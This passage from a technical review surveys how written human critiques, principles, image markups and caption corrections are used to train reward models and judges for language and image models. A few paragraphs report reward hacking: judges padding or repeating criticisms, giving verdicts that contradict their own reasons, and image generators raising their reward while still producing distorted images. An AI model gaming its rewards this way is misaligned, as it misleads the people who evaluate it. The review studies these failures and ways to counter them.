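The last filter was by far the strictest. Of 1.2 million extracted principles, about 100,000 remained, and merging the annotators' matching versions reduced these to 33,000. Loosening the similarity threshold left 95,000 merged principles and tightening it left 11,000, but both changes produced worse reward models. Three volunteers checked 126 of the extracted judgements against the comments, and a majority of the volunteers agreed with 88.9% of the judgements.

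The reward model reads a prompt, an answer and a principle, and predicts "Yes" or "No". Its reward is

log P(Yes) − log P(No)

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and "No" 0.1, the reward is about 2.2. A reward of zero means that the model gives both answers the same probability, whereas zero has no fixed meaning for a Bradley–Terry reward.

One version, based on Llama 3.3 70B, predicts the verdict directly in less than a tenth of a second. The other, a generative reward model based on Qwen3-32B, reasons first and takes more than ten seconds.

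### Results of the principle-based reward models

To test whether the comments are more useful than plain choices, the researchers needed both kinds of feedback on the same answers. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (*HelpSteer3-Preference*, 2025) had already collected human choices for 40,476 pairs of the HelpSteer3 answers. The baseline is a Bradley–Terry model trained on these choices.

RM-Bench and JudgeBench mainly test whether a reward model can identify the correct answer. Wang and colleagues built PrincipleBench to cover other qualities, such as clarity and lack of repetition. It has 487 pairs of answers from HelpSteer3's validation data. For each pair, three annotators agreed that one answer satisfied a principle and the other did not.

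| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | PrincipleBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on choices (Bradley–Terry) | 78.5 | 68.9 | 89.5 |
| Trained on principles, immediate verdict | 83.6 | 76.3 | 91.6 |
| Trained on principles, reasoning first | 86.2 | 81.4 | 83.8 |

The fairest comparison is between the first two rows, because both models started from Llama 3.3 70B. The principles helped most on RM-Bench's hard pairs, where the wrong answer has the more polished presentation. Accuracy rose from 64.2% to 80.5% on those pairs but fell from 89.2% to 85.5% on the easy ones. A model that has to judge only factual accuracy is probably less influenced by presentation.

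However, Wang and colleagues gave the model a different principle for each category of test question, while the Bradley–Terry model got none. Some of the principles are strange. For JudgeBench's reasoning questions, they used "ethical compliance", which has no obvious connection to reasoning. If they chose it because the model scored well with it on the test, the result is inflated.

When the principle-trained model had to judge everything by "accuracy of information", it scored 81.9 on RM-Bench and 70.9 on JudgeBench. A model trained only on whether annotators had rated each answer helpful overall scored 79.9 and 71.4. Choosing a principle for each category therefore accounted for nearly half of the principle-trained model's advantage over this second model on RM-Bench, and all of it on JudgeBench. Written comments seem most valuable when the developer knows which quality to ask about.

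On PrincipleBench, the 2.1-point difference between the first two models is about ten pairs and could be chance. The Bradley–Terry model did well there without being told the principle, perhaps because an answer with one clear fault is usually worse overall. The reasoning model did worse than both. Wang and colleagues suspect that its earlier training on mathematics and code makes it focus too much on correctness.

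They also used the reasoning model to train Qwen3-32B. For each prompt, the reasoning model judged Qwen3-32B's new answers by a principle taken from human comments on an older answer, so one set of comments could guide many new answers. Qwen3-32B's score on Arena Hard v2, a harder version of the benchmark, rose from 44.0 to 55.6, compared with 47.5 when the Bradley–Terry model gave the rewards. The gap is much larger than the margin of error, but the principles may explain only part of it, because the reasoning model also reasoned before judging, unlike the Bradley–Terry model.

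General models have since caught up with these specialised ones. *Skill-RM* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-27B, an open model prompted as a judge, scores 89.8 on RM-Bench and 80.8 on JudgeBench. A developer who only needs verdicts on correctness now has little reason to collect comments. The comments can still help train a judge's reasoning, and Wang and colleagues at Alibaba use those from HelpSteer3 to provide process rewards.

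## Extending a few thousand human critiques to plain preference data

In 2026, several groups used the HelpSteer3 comments to train generative reward models, and some tried to apply what the models learned to preference pairs without comments.

### Right verdicts with flawed critiques

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the problem these groups wanted to solve. A user asked for ads for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. One answer broke the limit and never named the product, so people preferred the other. OpenAI's models o3 and o3-mini both picked the preferred answer. o3 had checked the length and noticed the missing name, but o3-mini chose the answer for its emoji and the heading "Under 100 Characters". o3-mini would probably have favored an answer that broke the limit just as much if it had the same heading.

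Wang and colleagues at Alibaba, a separate team, measured how often this happens. For HelpSteer3 pairs that a judge had decided correctly, they checked whether its critique shared the main arguments of the human one. The critique failed this check in 26% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for RM-R1, a 7-billion-parameter reward model. On mathematics problems, the same models very rarely reached a right answer through invalid reasoning.

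The number of possible answers explains much of this difference. Suppose half of a judge's critiques are careless. If careless critiques reach the right verdict 50% of the time and careful ones 90%, then 25 of every 70 right verdicts, or 36%, come from careless critiques. If the task is instead to find a number, and careless work finds it only 2% of the time while careful work still finds it 90% of the time, then careless work accounts for one in 46 right answers, or about 2%.

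The measured rates depend heavily on the reference. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) report a rate of only 12% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on HelpSteer3. They used Gemini 3 Pro to merge the human comments on each pair into one explanation, then to check whether a judge's critique captured the decisive points. Gemini 3 Pro's own rate was 5.6%, which may be so low because it was grading its own critiques. Both teams' rates measure disagreement with a reference, and a critique that names a different fault may still be sound.

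Training on verdicts alone can make critiques worse. When Wang, Liu and colleagues trained a judge this way, the share of its stated reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. Lai and colleagues found that verdict-only training raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of its correct verdicts that came with flawed critiques rose from 40% to 47%. In an 8-billion-parameter model, that share hardly changed.

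Flawed critiques can matter a great deal when a judge provides rewards, even if its verdicts are right. Lai and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-8B with two judges that had nearly equal accuracy on HelpSteer3. When the verdict was right, Qwen3-14B's critiques were flawed 40% of the time and RRM-32B's 59%. Rewards rose steadily in both runs, but the copy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on benchmarks while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. The judges differ in other ways too, so this comparison can't establish that the critiques caused the collapse, but it does show that judges with similar benchmark accuracy can be very different reward models.

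### Human critiques as a process reward

Wang and colleagues developed RM-NLHF (reward modeling from natural language human feedback), which rewards a judge when its critique resembles the human one.

To choose a way of scoring critiques, they labelled 49 critiques by hand as correct or incorrect and tested how well language models could reproduce the labels. GPT-5-mini agreed with 49% of the labels when it assessed each critique directly, which is no better than chance. When it could compare the critique's main arguments with those of a human critique, it agreed with 86%. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 73% to 92%. The sample is tiny, and the labellers may also have relied on the human critiques. Still, GPT-5-mini got 18 more of the 49 right, so the human critiques apparently contained information it couldn't work out alone.

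During training, GPT-5-mini lists the arguments in the judge's critique and the human critique that could each decide the comparison on their own, then counts how many the two critiques share. It then calculates F1, the harmonic mean of the share of the judge's arguments that match human ones and the share of the human arguments that the judge covers. The process reward is 1 if F1 is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. For example, if the human critique has two such arguments and the judge's has three, matching both human arguments gives an F1 of 0.8 and a reward of 1, while matching only one gives an F1 of 0.4 and a reward of 0.

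The full reward for a critique and its verdict is

- −1 if the output has the wrong format
- 0 if the verdict is wrong
- 1 + λ × process reward if the verdict is right

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the critique. A right verdict therefore always earns more than a wrong one.

During training, the judge writes eight critiques of the same pair, and the algorithm makes those with above-average rewards more likely. If all eight verdicts are right, verdict-only training gives every critique the same reward and the judge learns nothing from the pair. Adding the extra term with λ = 0.5 gives critiques that resemble the human one a reward of 1.5 and the others 1, so the judge can still learn which critiques were better.

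The judge learned to exploit the process reward. Wang and colleagues at first rewarded only the share of human arguments covered, and the judge began writing very long lists of criticisms. Even with F1, it eventually began repeating the same criticism, so they told GPT-5-mini to give repetitive critiques a score of zero.

### Predicting the reward where no human critique exists

Only 36,255 of the 164,062 training pairs in RM-NLHF had human critiques. For the rest, Wang and colleagues trained a second model, MetaRM, to predict the reward. MetaRM starts as a copy of the judge, with the last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Its input is the prompt, both answers and the judge's critique, but no human critique. On pairs without human critiques, the reward for a correct verdict is 1 or MetaRM's prediction, whichever is larger.

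MetaRM first learns from eight sampled critiques of each HelpSteer3 pair. Each step of the main training then works as follows:

1. The judge writes new critiques for a batch of pairs.
2. GPT-5-mini scores the critiques of pairs that have a human critique.
3. MetaRM trains on these new scores.
4. The updated MetaRM predicts rewards for the critiques of plain pairs.
5. The judge trains on both sets of rewards.

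The third step is there because MetaRM, like other reward models, becomes less accurate as training changes the text it scores. When the researchers kept MetaRM fixed, its accuracy declined over the run.

A smaller experiment measured the effect on the judge, using the critiques for only half of HelpSteer3. The scores are average accuracies on seven benchmarks.

| Reward on pairs without a critique | Qwen-based judge, 7B | Llama-based judge, 8B |
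|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 53.5% | 61.7% |
| Fixed MetaRM | 54.9% | 62.7% |
| MetaRM updated during training | 55.5% | 63.6% |

Using a MetaRM added at least a point for either judge, and updating it added less than another point. Updating it too aggressively was worse than leaving it fixed. Wang and colleagues report that the setup in the first row, which used critiques on one half of the data and only verdicts on the other, did worse than ignoring the critiques altogether. They attribute this to the inconsistent rewards.

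### What RM-NLHF gained

The paper reports a larger benefit from the process reward than its results support. The reported average for the 7-billion-parameter judge across the seven benchmarks is 64.8%, compared with 61.6% for a version trained on the same data without the process reward. But the seven scores listed for the full method average 63.4%, so the gain is 1.9 points, not 3.2. Scores still improved on every benchmark, by 0.4 points on LitBench to 3.2 on RewardBench 2.

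The correct average also weakens two other findings. Giving process rewards to wrong verdicts lowered the average by 0.6 points, not the 2.0 that the printed figures imply. Wang and colleagues conclude that MetaRM works better when it learns only from HelpSteer3 than when it also learns from the plain pairs, but with the corrected average the difference is only 0.1 points.

A 32-billion-parameter version averaged 73.0%, slightly above Gemini 2.5 Pro's 72.3%. The researchers report no verdict-only model of that size trained on the same data, so it is unclear how much the critiques contributed.

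The gains were larger when the judges were used to train another model. The researchers trained two copies of a different 7-billion-parameter model, one with the full 7-billion-parameter RM-NLHF judge and one with the verdict-only judge. On Arena Hard v2, the RM-NLHF copy won 52% of comparisons and the other won 39%, averaged over four LLM judges. The lead was 23 points with Gemini 3 Pro judging, but only five or six with Qwen3-Max-Thinking or Kimi K2.5. The RM-NLHF copy gave shorter answers, so a preference for longer answers doesn't explain its lead.

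Results were similar for selecting code on HumanEval+, which is scored with tests rather than an LLM judge. Single answers passed 77% of the problems. Using RM-NLHF to select the best of eight answers raised this to 86%, but using the verdict-only judge lowered it to 75%, so developers would have done better without that judge. A two-point gain in average accuracy can understate how much a judge has improved, perhaps because training and selection both favor answers that the judge overrates.

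### A stricter reward for matching reasons

RC-GRPO, the method of Wang, Liu and colleagues, sets a stricter standard for the critique. GPT-5 splits the HelpSteer3 comments on each pair into separate, specific reasons, and the judge has to list its own reasons in order of importance. Another model then matches the two lists one to one, so that a vague reason can't count as several matches.

The score for the reasons is average precision, which is higher when the judge lists the matching reasons first. For example, if people gave four reasons and the judge's first and third reasons match two of them, the share of the judge's reasons that match is 1 after the first reason and 2/3 after the third. The score is the sum of these shares divided by the number of human reasons, (1 + 2/3) / 4, or 0.42. If the judge's first and second reasons had matched instead, it would be 0.5.

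RC-GRPO multiplies this score by 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. A right verdict with no matching reasons gets a reward of 0, whereas RM-NLHF would give it 1. Both parts are needed, because judges rewarded only for their reasons learned to give verdicts that contradicted those reasons.

A 30-billion-parameter judge trained with RC-GRPO scored 87.1% on RM-Bench and 82.0% on JudgeBench, compared with 84.9% and 75.7% after verdict-only training. It also recovered 37% of the human reasons on HelpSteer3, compared with 25% before training and 21% after verdict-only training. Little of this improvement carried over to creative writing, where the reasons came from a different group of annotators and the judge recovered 25% of them, compared with 24% before training.

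RC-GRPO can't learn from preference pairs without human reasons, which Wang, Liu and colleagues consider its main limitation. They doubt that language models can yet replace the annotators, because even the strongest models they tested recovered only about 40% of the human reasons. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the models could list only five reasons, and a reason the annotators didn't mention may still be good.

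### How EnGRICH turns critiques into rubrics

EnGRICH, which Li and colleagues published in October 2026, extends human critiques to plain pairs by learning to write a rubric for each pair, a list of up to five specific points that a good critique should make. The rubric is more detailed than MetaRM's single score for a critique, from which the judge can learn that something is wrong but not what.

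Preparing the system means training a rubric generator and then a verifier. Qwen3.7-Max, a much stronger model that acts as a teacher, turns each of the 12,000 human critiques into a reference rubric. The generator learns to write similar rubrics from only the prompt and the two answers. The verifier then learns from the teacher's labels to compare a judge's critique with a rubric and mark each point as matched, missing or incorrect. The judge, generator and verifier are all small add-ons to the same base model.

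If m points are matched, u are missing and e are incorrect, the score is

Keypoint-F1 = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

A rubric for the Titanic answers in the first section might have these four points:

- Answer A gives the number of deaths as the number of survivors.
- Answer A includes an irrelevant sentence about the shipyard.
- Answer B gives the right number of survivors.
- Answer B leaves out the day of the sinking.

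Suppose a judge prefers answer B, correctly explains the mistake about survivors and notes that B has the right figure, but says that both answers give the full date. It has matched two points, missed the shipyard and got the date wrong. Its score is 4 / (4 + 1 + 2), or 0.57. If it had said nothing about the date, the score would be 4 / (4 + 2), or 0.67, so a false statement lowers the score more than an omission does.

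The reward has the same form as in RM-NLHF, with λ = 0.5 and Keypoint-F1 as the process reward. The judge's correct verdict would therefore receive a reward of 1.29 with the false statement and 1.33 without it.

Keypoint-F1 checks only the points in the rubric, so the judge could also claim that answer B misspelled "Titanic" without lowering its score. RM-NLHF's score would fall if the judge presented such a claim as a main argument. EnGRICH's critiques were about as long as those of the other methods, so the judge doesn't seem to have exploited this by adding more and more claims.

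The rubric also helps when all eight of a judge's verdicts on a pair are wrong. Their rewards are then equal, so the judge would learn nothing from the pair in ordinary training. EnGRICH picks one of the failed critiques and has the judge revise it after seeing the rubric with the verifier's labels, but not the correct verdict. If the revised critique ends in the right verdict, it replaces the failed one, and the judge is trained to produce it without the rubric or labels.

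The rubric generator keeps learning alongside the judge. A rubric earns a higher reward if the scores it produces rank the judge's eight critiques in the right order. On pairs with a human critique, critiques with correct verdicts should rank first, and the reference rubric sets the order among critiques with the same verdict. On the 48,000 plain pairs, critiques with correct verdicts only have to rank above those with wrong ones. After training, developers need only the judge.

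### EnGRICH compared with the other methods

Li and colleagues trained two base models with each method and tested them on seven benchmarks, six of which RM-NLHF had also used. The table gives average accuracy.

| Training method | Training pairs | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| Imitating human critiques | 12,000 | 61.4% | 65.2% |
| Verdict only | 60,000 | 65.9% | 67.4% |
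| RC-GRPO | 12,000 | 65.9% | 66.6% |
| RM-NLHF | 60,000 | 66.2% | 67.2% |
| EnGRICH | 60,000 | 69.2% | 70.3% |

EnGRICH beat verdict-only training on all seven benchmarks with both models, by about three points on average. Such a consistent lead is unlikely to be due to chance. Training Qwen3-4B to imitate the critiques made it worse, much as training on written justifications had hurt performance in the HelpSteer2 experiments.

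RM-NLHF performed about the same as verdict-only training, scoring 0.3 points higher on one model and 0.2 lower on the other. Its developers had reported a gain of 1.9 points, but they used three times as many human critiques and different base models. Researchers also tend to tune their own method more carefully than its rivals. Even so, this result is a reason to doubt that RM-NLHF reliably helps with only 12,000 critiques.

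RC-GRPO came close to verdict-only training with a fifth of the pairs, so its result is more encouraging than it looks. But Li and colleagues didn't train a verdict-only judge on the same 12,000 pairs, so we don't know whether the human reasons made up for having fewer pairs.

Training with the improved judges also produced better models. Li and colleagues used the Gemma judges to train copies of another Qwen model, which had scored 84.8% on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check. The copy trained with EnGRICH scored 87.1%, while the copy trained with the verdict-only judge fell to 83.7%. The EnGRICH copy also did best on general requests and creative writing, though LLM judges scored those tests.

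### Which parts of EnGRICH matter

The researchers removed parts of EnGRICH one at a time. The last two columns show how often a correct verdict came with a flawed critique, under RM-NLHF's definition and with GPT-5.5 making the comparison.

| Version | Accuracy, Qwen3-4B | Accuracy, Gemma3-12B | Flawed critiques, Qwen3-4B | Flawed critiques, Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full EnGRICH | 69.2% | 70.3% | 28% | 17% |
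| No revision of failed critiques | 68.3% | 69.3% | 30% | 20% |
| No Keypoint-F1 in the reward | 66.9% | 68.2% | 34% | 26% |
| Rubrics used only on the 12,000 critiqued pairs | 67.2% | 67.4% | 33% | 22% |
| Rubric generator fixed after its initial training | 66.2% | 66.7% | 34% | 23% |

The fourth row is the most direct test of extending critiques to plain data. When the judge received help from rubrics only on the pairs with human critiques, accuracy fell by 2.0 points for Qwen and 3.0 for Gemma, which erased Gemma's advantage over verdict-only training. Unlike in Wang and colleagues' work, using critiques on only part of the data was not harmful here, but it brought much less benefit.

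In the last row, where the rubric generator learned from the human critiques and then stayed fixed, accuracy was close to that of verdict-only training or below it. Learning from the critiques is therefore not enough for the generator to label everything else. HelpSteer3 covers general requests, code and science, while the plain pairs include safety questions, competition mathematics and short stories. The generator apparently needs to adapt to these subjects, and on the plain pairs it can learn only from the recorded winners.

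### How much of the gain comes from people?

Li and colleagues also trained versions with 0, 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000 human critiques, keeping the same 60,000 pairs and winners. They report that accuracy, the quality of the judge's critiques and the correctness of the rubrics all improved as the number of human critiques grew, and that even the smaller sets brought gains. The verifier hardly improved, and they suggest that an untrained base model might work in its place.

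This result doesn't isolate the value of human critiques, because every additional critique came with a rubric written by Qwen3.7-Max. In the run with no human critiques, the rubric generator and verifier received no initial training, so they lacked Qwen's rubrics as well as the human feedback. A 4-billion-parameter model could learn a lot about writing precise, checkable criticisms from a much stronger model, even if the human comments behind the rubrics added little.

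Researchers could test whether the human critiques are needed by having Qwen3.7-Max write rubrics for the same 12,000 pairs using only the answers and the recorded winners. If EnGRICH worked just as well with these rubrics, the critiques would be unnecessary. Li and colleagues don't report this experiment.

R-Align comes closer to testing this, because most of its reference explanations contain no human reasoning. For HelpSteer3, Gemini 3 Pro summarised the human comments. For the other training pairs, Lai and colleagues gave Gemini the answers and the winner and had it explain why that answer was better. Their judge received a reward of 1 if its verdict was right and another model, GPT-OSS-120B, decided that its critique captured the main points of the reference, and 0 otherwise.

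With a 14-billion-parameter judge, 29% of critiques on HelpSteer3 were flawed after R-Align training, compared with 47% after verdict-only training. R-Align raised accuracy by less than a point on HelpSteer3 and by four points on RewardBench 2, but did not raise it on a third benchmark. Qwen3-8B averaged 61.7 over eight benchmarks when trained with the R-Align judge and 59.4 with the verdict-only judge. References written mostly by a strong model can therefore produce useful gains, although Lai and colleagues didn't test how much the human comments in HelpSteer3 contributed.

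They also found that the share of pairs with both a correct verdict and a matching critique predicted the trained model's quality far better than accuracy alone did. On HelpSteer3, the correlation was 0.95 for this share and 0.37 for accuracy. The calculation used only a handful of judges, several of them versions of the same model, so the exact figures mean little.

The strongest evidence that human critiques help is still the small test by Wang and colleagues, in which GPT-5-mini could hardly recognise a good critique without them. But Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with 73% of the hand labels without seeing a human critique, and Qwen3.7-Max is a newer model. A stronger teacher is likely to benefit less from human critiques of faults that anyone can check, such as a wrong figure or a broken length limit. People's reasons are harder to replace for judging what readers want.

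## Marked-up images and corrected image descriptions

Fine-grained feedback works for images as well as text. A person can mark a six-fingered hand in a generated picture, or correct a caption that mentions a dog when the picture doesn't show one. Researchers have used such feedback to improve image generators, which turn a written prompt into a picture, and vision-language models, which describe pictures and answer questions about them.

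### Marking faults in generated images

Liang, He and colleagues (2023), in *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation*, describe RichHF-18K, a Google dataset of detailed feedback on about 18,000 images. The images came mostly from versions of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, and only about 10% of the pictures in the source collection were free of visible faults. For each image, an annotator

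- clicks on places that look distorted or implausible
- clicks on places that don't match the prompt
- clicks on the words in the prompt that the image gets wrong or leaves out
- gives scores from 1 to 5 for plausibility, match with the prompt, aesthetics and overall quality.

Each click marks a disk with a radius of one-twentieth of the image's height. Clicking is much faster than drawing boxes, and a few disks can cover an irregular shape. Three people annotated each image. The researchers averaged their scores, took a majority vote on the words and averaged the disks into a heatmap, which gives every point in the image a value. If two annotators marked a hand, the hand gets a value of 2/3.

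The work took 27 annotators about 3,000 hours, or a little over three minutes per person per image. Their scores were within one point of each other on about 85% of images. The annotators marked faces and hands more often than necessary, though the researchers consider this a minor problem.

Liang and colleagues then trained a model on 16,000 of the images to predict all of this feedback. The model takes an image and its prompt, and outputs two heatmaps, four scores, and a copy of the prompt with a marker after each word that doesn't match the image.

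On about 1,000 test images, the model's predicted plausibility scores had a correlation of 0.69 with the human scores. The model was much worse at finding the words that annotators had marked as wrong. For every 100 such words, it found about 34 and mistakenly flagged about 21 others.

### Selecting training images and repairing faults

The researchers used the predictor to improve Muse, another Google image generator:

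1. A language model writes 12,564 prompts.
2. Muse makes eight images for each prompt.
3. The predictor scores their plausibility from 0 to 1, and the best image joins the training set if its score is above 0.8.
4. Muse trains on the selected images.

Six people then compared images from the old and new versions of Muse on 100 other prompts, without knowing which version had made which image. They found the new version's image more plausible in 52% of comparisons and the old version's in 17%, a gap too large to be explained by chance. They saw no difference in the other 31%.

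This is also good evidence that the predictor transfers to other generators, since Muse works differently from Stable Diffusion and made none of the images in the training data. But the evaluators judged only plausibility, which the researchers had selected for, so the new images could have matched their prompts less well. Liang and colleagues also didn't try selecting images with a reward model trained on choices alone, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the detailed labels added.

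The heatmaps can guide repairs. The researchers turn the most suspicious regions into a mask, use Muse to redraw the masked area several times, and keep the version with the highest predicted plausibility. Their examples look convincing, but they report no human ratings of the repairs. The same predictor both finds the faults and scores the repairs, so any fault it fails to detect will survive both steps.

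*RPO* (2025) tested a related way of repairing images, in which GPT-4o writes editing instructions and another model carries them out. According to automatic reward models, GPT-4o wrote better instructions when it didn't criticise the image first. As in NVIDIA's experiments with text, criticism from a model that hasn't been trained for the task is not reliably useful.

### A stronger predictor from the same labels

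Two years later, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a newer model, *ImageDoctor*, on the same human labels. It first draws boxes around suspicious regions, then writes its reasoning, and finally gives scores and heatmaps. RichHF-18K had no written reasoning, so the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash write it, showing it the human scores and marked regions. They then used reinforcement learning to reward ImageDoctor for matching the human scores and marks.

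The table shows correlations with human feedback on the RichHF-18K test set. PickScore is a reward model trained on people's choices between two images.

| Prediction | PickScore | Liang and colleagues | ImageDoctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility score | 0.010 | 0.693 | 0.727 |
| Score for match with the prompt | 0.346 | 0.474 | 0.808 |
| Aesthetics score | 0.131 | 0.600 | 0.681 |
| Overall score | 0.202 | 0.580 | 0.745 |
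| Heatmap of implausible regions | – | 0.556 | 0.571 |
| Heatmap of mismatches with the prompt | – | 0.212 | 0.225 |

PickScore's results look worse than they are. It learned to compare images made from one prompt, and this test compares scores across different prompts.

ImageDoctor raised the average correlation of the four scores from 0.586 to 0.741. Almost half of this gain came from the newer base model, which reached 0.660 when Guo and colleagues trained it only to output scores. The written reasoning mattered less, since removing it lowered the average from 0.720 to 0.708 before reinforcement learning.

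The heatmaps barely improved, which suggests that the labels are now the limiting factor. Liang and colleagues had already suspected that the marks for mismatches were noisy. If a prompt asks for two cats and the image shows one, there is no obvious place to click. Their guidelines told annotators to mark only the word for a missing object, so even a better model would have no location to learn from.

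Guo and colleagues also used several reward models to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 with reinforcement learning. In one version, they added ImageDoctor's heatmaps to the reward, so that training penalises a distorted hand more than the clean background. Wu and colleagues had done something similar for text by giving a reward after each sentence.

| Reward during training | ImageReward | CLIPScore | UnifiedReward |
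|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 0.818 | 0.951 | 2.903 |
| PickScore | 1.002 | 0.941 | 2.940 |
| Predictor of Liang and colleagues | 0.879 | 0.944 | 2.921 |
| ImageDoctor, scores only | 1.029 | 0.956 | 2.960 |
| ImageDoctor, scores and heatmaps | 1.100 | 0.969 | 3.000 |

The original RichHF-18K predictor did worse than PickScore on two of the three measures, so detailed human labels didn't guarantee a better reward. ImageDoctor did better than both, and adding its heatmaps improved the results further. However, all three measures are automatic, and one of them, ImageReward, was trained on people's rankings of whole images, so it may favour the same qualities as PickScore. *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* (2024) said it was unclear which kind of feedback best improves image generators. These results don't settle that question because they don't include human ratings.

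*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined widely used reward models for aesthetics, human preference and match with the prompt, and found that all of them tend to miss visual artifacts, so an image generator can earn higher rewards while still producing distorted images. The paper's remedy, ArtifactReward, uses a small amount of supervision to improve the wording of a judge's prompt until the judge can detect artifacts. This needs fewer of the scarce human labels than training a new predictor, and it targets artifacts, the fault that people mark most directly in RichHF-18K.

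### Human corrections of image descriptions

Vision-language models often describe things that aren't in the picture, an error known as hallucination. In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) had annotators correct such errors directly in 1,400 answers. The answers averaged 64 words, with 2.65 corrected passages each. About 41% of the corrections concerned objects, 20% positions and 17% numbers.

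The researchers trained on pairs of original and corrected answers, using a variant of DPO that gives corrected tokens five times the weight of unchanged ones. In a 60-token answer with ten corrected tokens, the corrections then make up half of the total weight instead of a sixth.

The researchers tested the trained model on 146 questions and had people mark the errors in its answers. The share of answers with any false statement fell from 74.7% to 55.5%. About half of this drop came from a separate step, fine-tuning on an existing set of human answers to questions about images, which alone lowered the rate to 65.1%. That step did not reduce invented objects, which appeared in 33.6% of answers at the start, 34.3% after that step and 21.9% after training on the corrections. The extra weight on corrected tokens made little difference. With ordinary DPO, 57.5% of answers contained errors, about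 three more answers than with the extra weight.

The model also seemed to learn more from each correction than from each ranking. Trained on only 200 corrections, it made errors about as often as a model trained on roughly ten times as many human rankings from another project. The tenfold difference is large, even though the comparison may favor the corrections, which came from RLHF-V's own annotation project and targeted false statements directly, while the rankings judged whole answers.

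Yu and colleagues also tried fine-tuning their model on 1,200 descriptions by GPT-4V, a much stronger model. The share of answers with an error rose from 55.5% to 75.3%. The model mentioned nearly twice as many objects but couldn't see them any better. This is an exception to the earlier advice to try a strong model's answers before its preference labels. Training a weaker model on answers that contain more detail than it can perceive may teach it to guess.

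### A detector trained on GPT-4's annotations

RLHF-V has no feedback model, so each new correction needs a person. Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision Language Models*, built a system that makes corrections automatically:

1. A vision-language model writes descriptions of images and answers to questions about them.
2. GPT-4 or GPT-4V checks each sentence. If the sentence is false, it records whether the error concerns an object, an attribute or a relationship, explains the error and rates its severity from 1 to 3.
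3. An open vision-language model trains on these annotations and becomes the detector.
4. The detector marks false sentences in new answers, and LLaVA, another open model, rewrites the answers.
5. The vision-language model trains on pairs of original and rewritten answers, with more weight on severe errors.

A five-sentence description with one invented object (severity 3) and one wrong colour (severity 1) has an average severity of 4/5, or 0.8, per sentence. A description of the same length with only the wrong colour has an average of 0.2, so training pushes less strongly against it.

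Most of the improvement depended on the detector. Before training, the model described absent objects in 46.3% of its answers. Training without the detector, which left LLaVA to find the errors as well as fix them, reduced this only to 42.1%. Training with the detector reduced it to 6.7%, and weighting by severity reduced it further to 5.3%. Training on GPT-4V's judgements of whole answers gave a rate of 17.0%.

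GPT-4 and GPT-4V, rather than people, produced the initial annotations. The system therefore shows how to extend a small set of detailed labels, but it doesn't show that a small set of human labels would be enough or that human labels would be better. GPT-4's consistent mistakes can also carry over into the rewritten answers.

People still contributed indirectly. GPT-4 worked from text, checking descriptions against lists of objects, attributes and positions that people had written for an older dataset, Visual Genome. This may explain why the detector outperformed GPT-4V. On a test set that Xiao and colleagues labelled by hand, the detector was right 87.3% of the time and GPT-4V 63.3%, because GPT-4V flagged almost everything as false. The gap was smaller on another team's benchmark, where the detector scored 86.9% and GPT-4V scored 80.8%, or 84.6% when it could use other visual tools.

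The lists could also introduce errors. If a description correctly mentions a cup that isn't on the list, GPT-4 may label the cup as made up. A detector trained on such labels would discourage true details as well as false ones. On a separate benchmark, AMBER, the trained model's coverage of the objects present fell slightly, from 51.0% to 47.3%, though a model can also become more cautious for other reasons.

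Xiao and colleagues estimate that 16,000 pairs cost $600 with their system, $1,600 with GPT-4V and $4,800 with people. The human estimate is based on a little over 20 seconds per pair, which seems far too short for someone to check and rewrite a paragraph, so the real saving is probably larger.

### Checking one claim at a time

*RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses no human labels or commercial models to judge answers. A vision-language model writes several answers to the same question, and a language model splits each answer into separate claims. The language model then turns each claim, such as "The clock reads around 11:20", into a yes-or-no question, which an open vision-language model answers. The answer with fewer rejected claims becomes the preferred one. The researchers also balance the lengths of preferred and rejected answers, since a shorter answer has fewer chances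 to be wrong.

Splitting the answers into claims made a weak judge much more useful. People agreed with 96.7% of the resulting preferences, compared with 66.7% when the same judge scored whole answers, though counting ties as agreement raised both figures. In a smaller experiment, the model trained with split claims described absent objects in 20.6% of its answers. The model trained on whole-answer scores did so in 53.1%, almost as often as the starting model.

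Yu and colleagues also compared their AI-labelled pairs with the human corrections from RLHF-V, using the same prompts and the same 7-billion-parameter LLaVA 1.5 model. The model mentioned objects that weren't in the image in 28.5% of its answers after training on the human corrections, and in 10.1% after training on the AI-labelled pairs.

This doesn't mean that the AI labels were more accurate. None of the answers in the released human dataset came from LLaVA 1.5, so people had corrected other models' mistakes. When the researchers replaced the preferred answers in their own pairs with the human-corrected texts, the rate rose from 10.1% to 25.7%, even though they considered those texts better. LLaVA 1.5 may have learned differences in style rather than accuracy. A fair comparison would have people correct LLaVA 1.5's own answers, which neither team tried.

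The two sources also work together. Adding the human corrections to the AI-labelled pairs reduced errors further, unlike in Google's experiments with text.

### Error rates on the same benchmarks

Object HalBench measures how often a detailed description mentions a common object that isn't in the image. MHumanEval is the set of 146 questions from the RLHF-V work, and people check the answers for errors of any kind. Each cell shows the share of answers with an error before and after training.

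| Method | Feedback | Model trained | Object HalBench | MHumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF-V | 1,400 human corrections | Muffin, 13B | 50.5% → 12.2% | 74.7% → 55.5% |
| Detect and rewrite | About 6,000 descriptions checked by GPT-4 and GPT-4V, then a detector | LLaVA 1.5, 13B | 46.3% → 5.3% | – |
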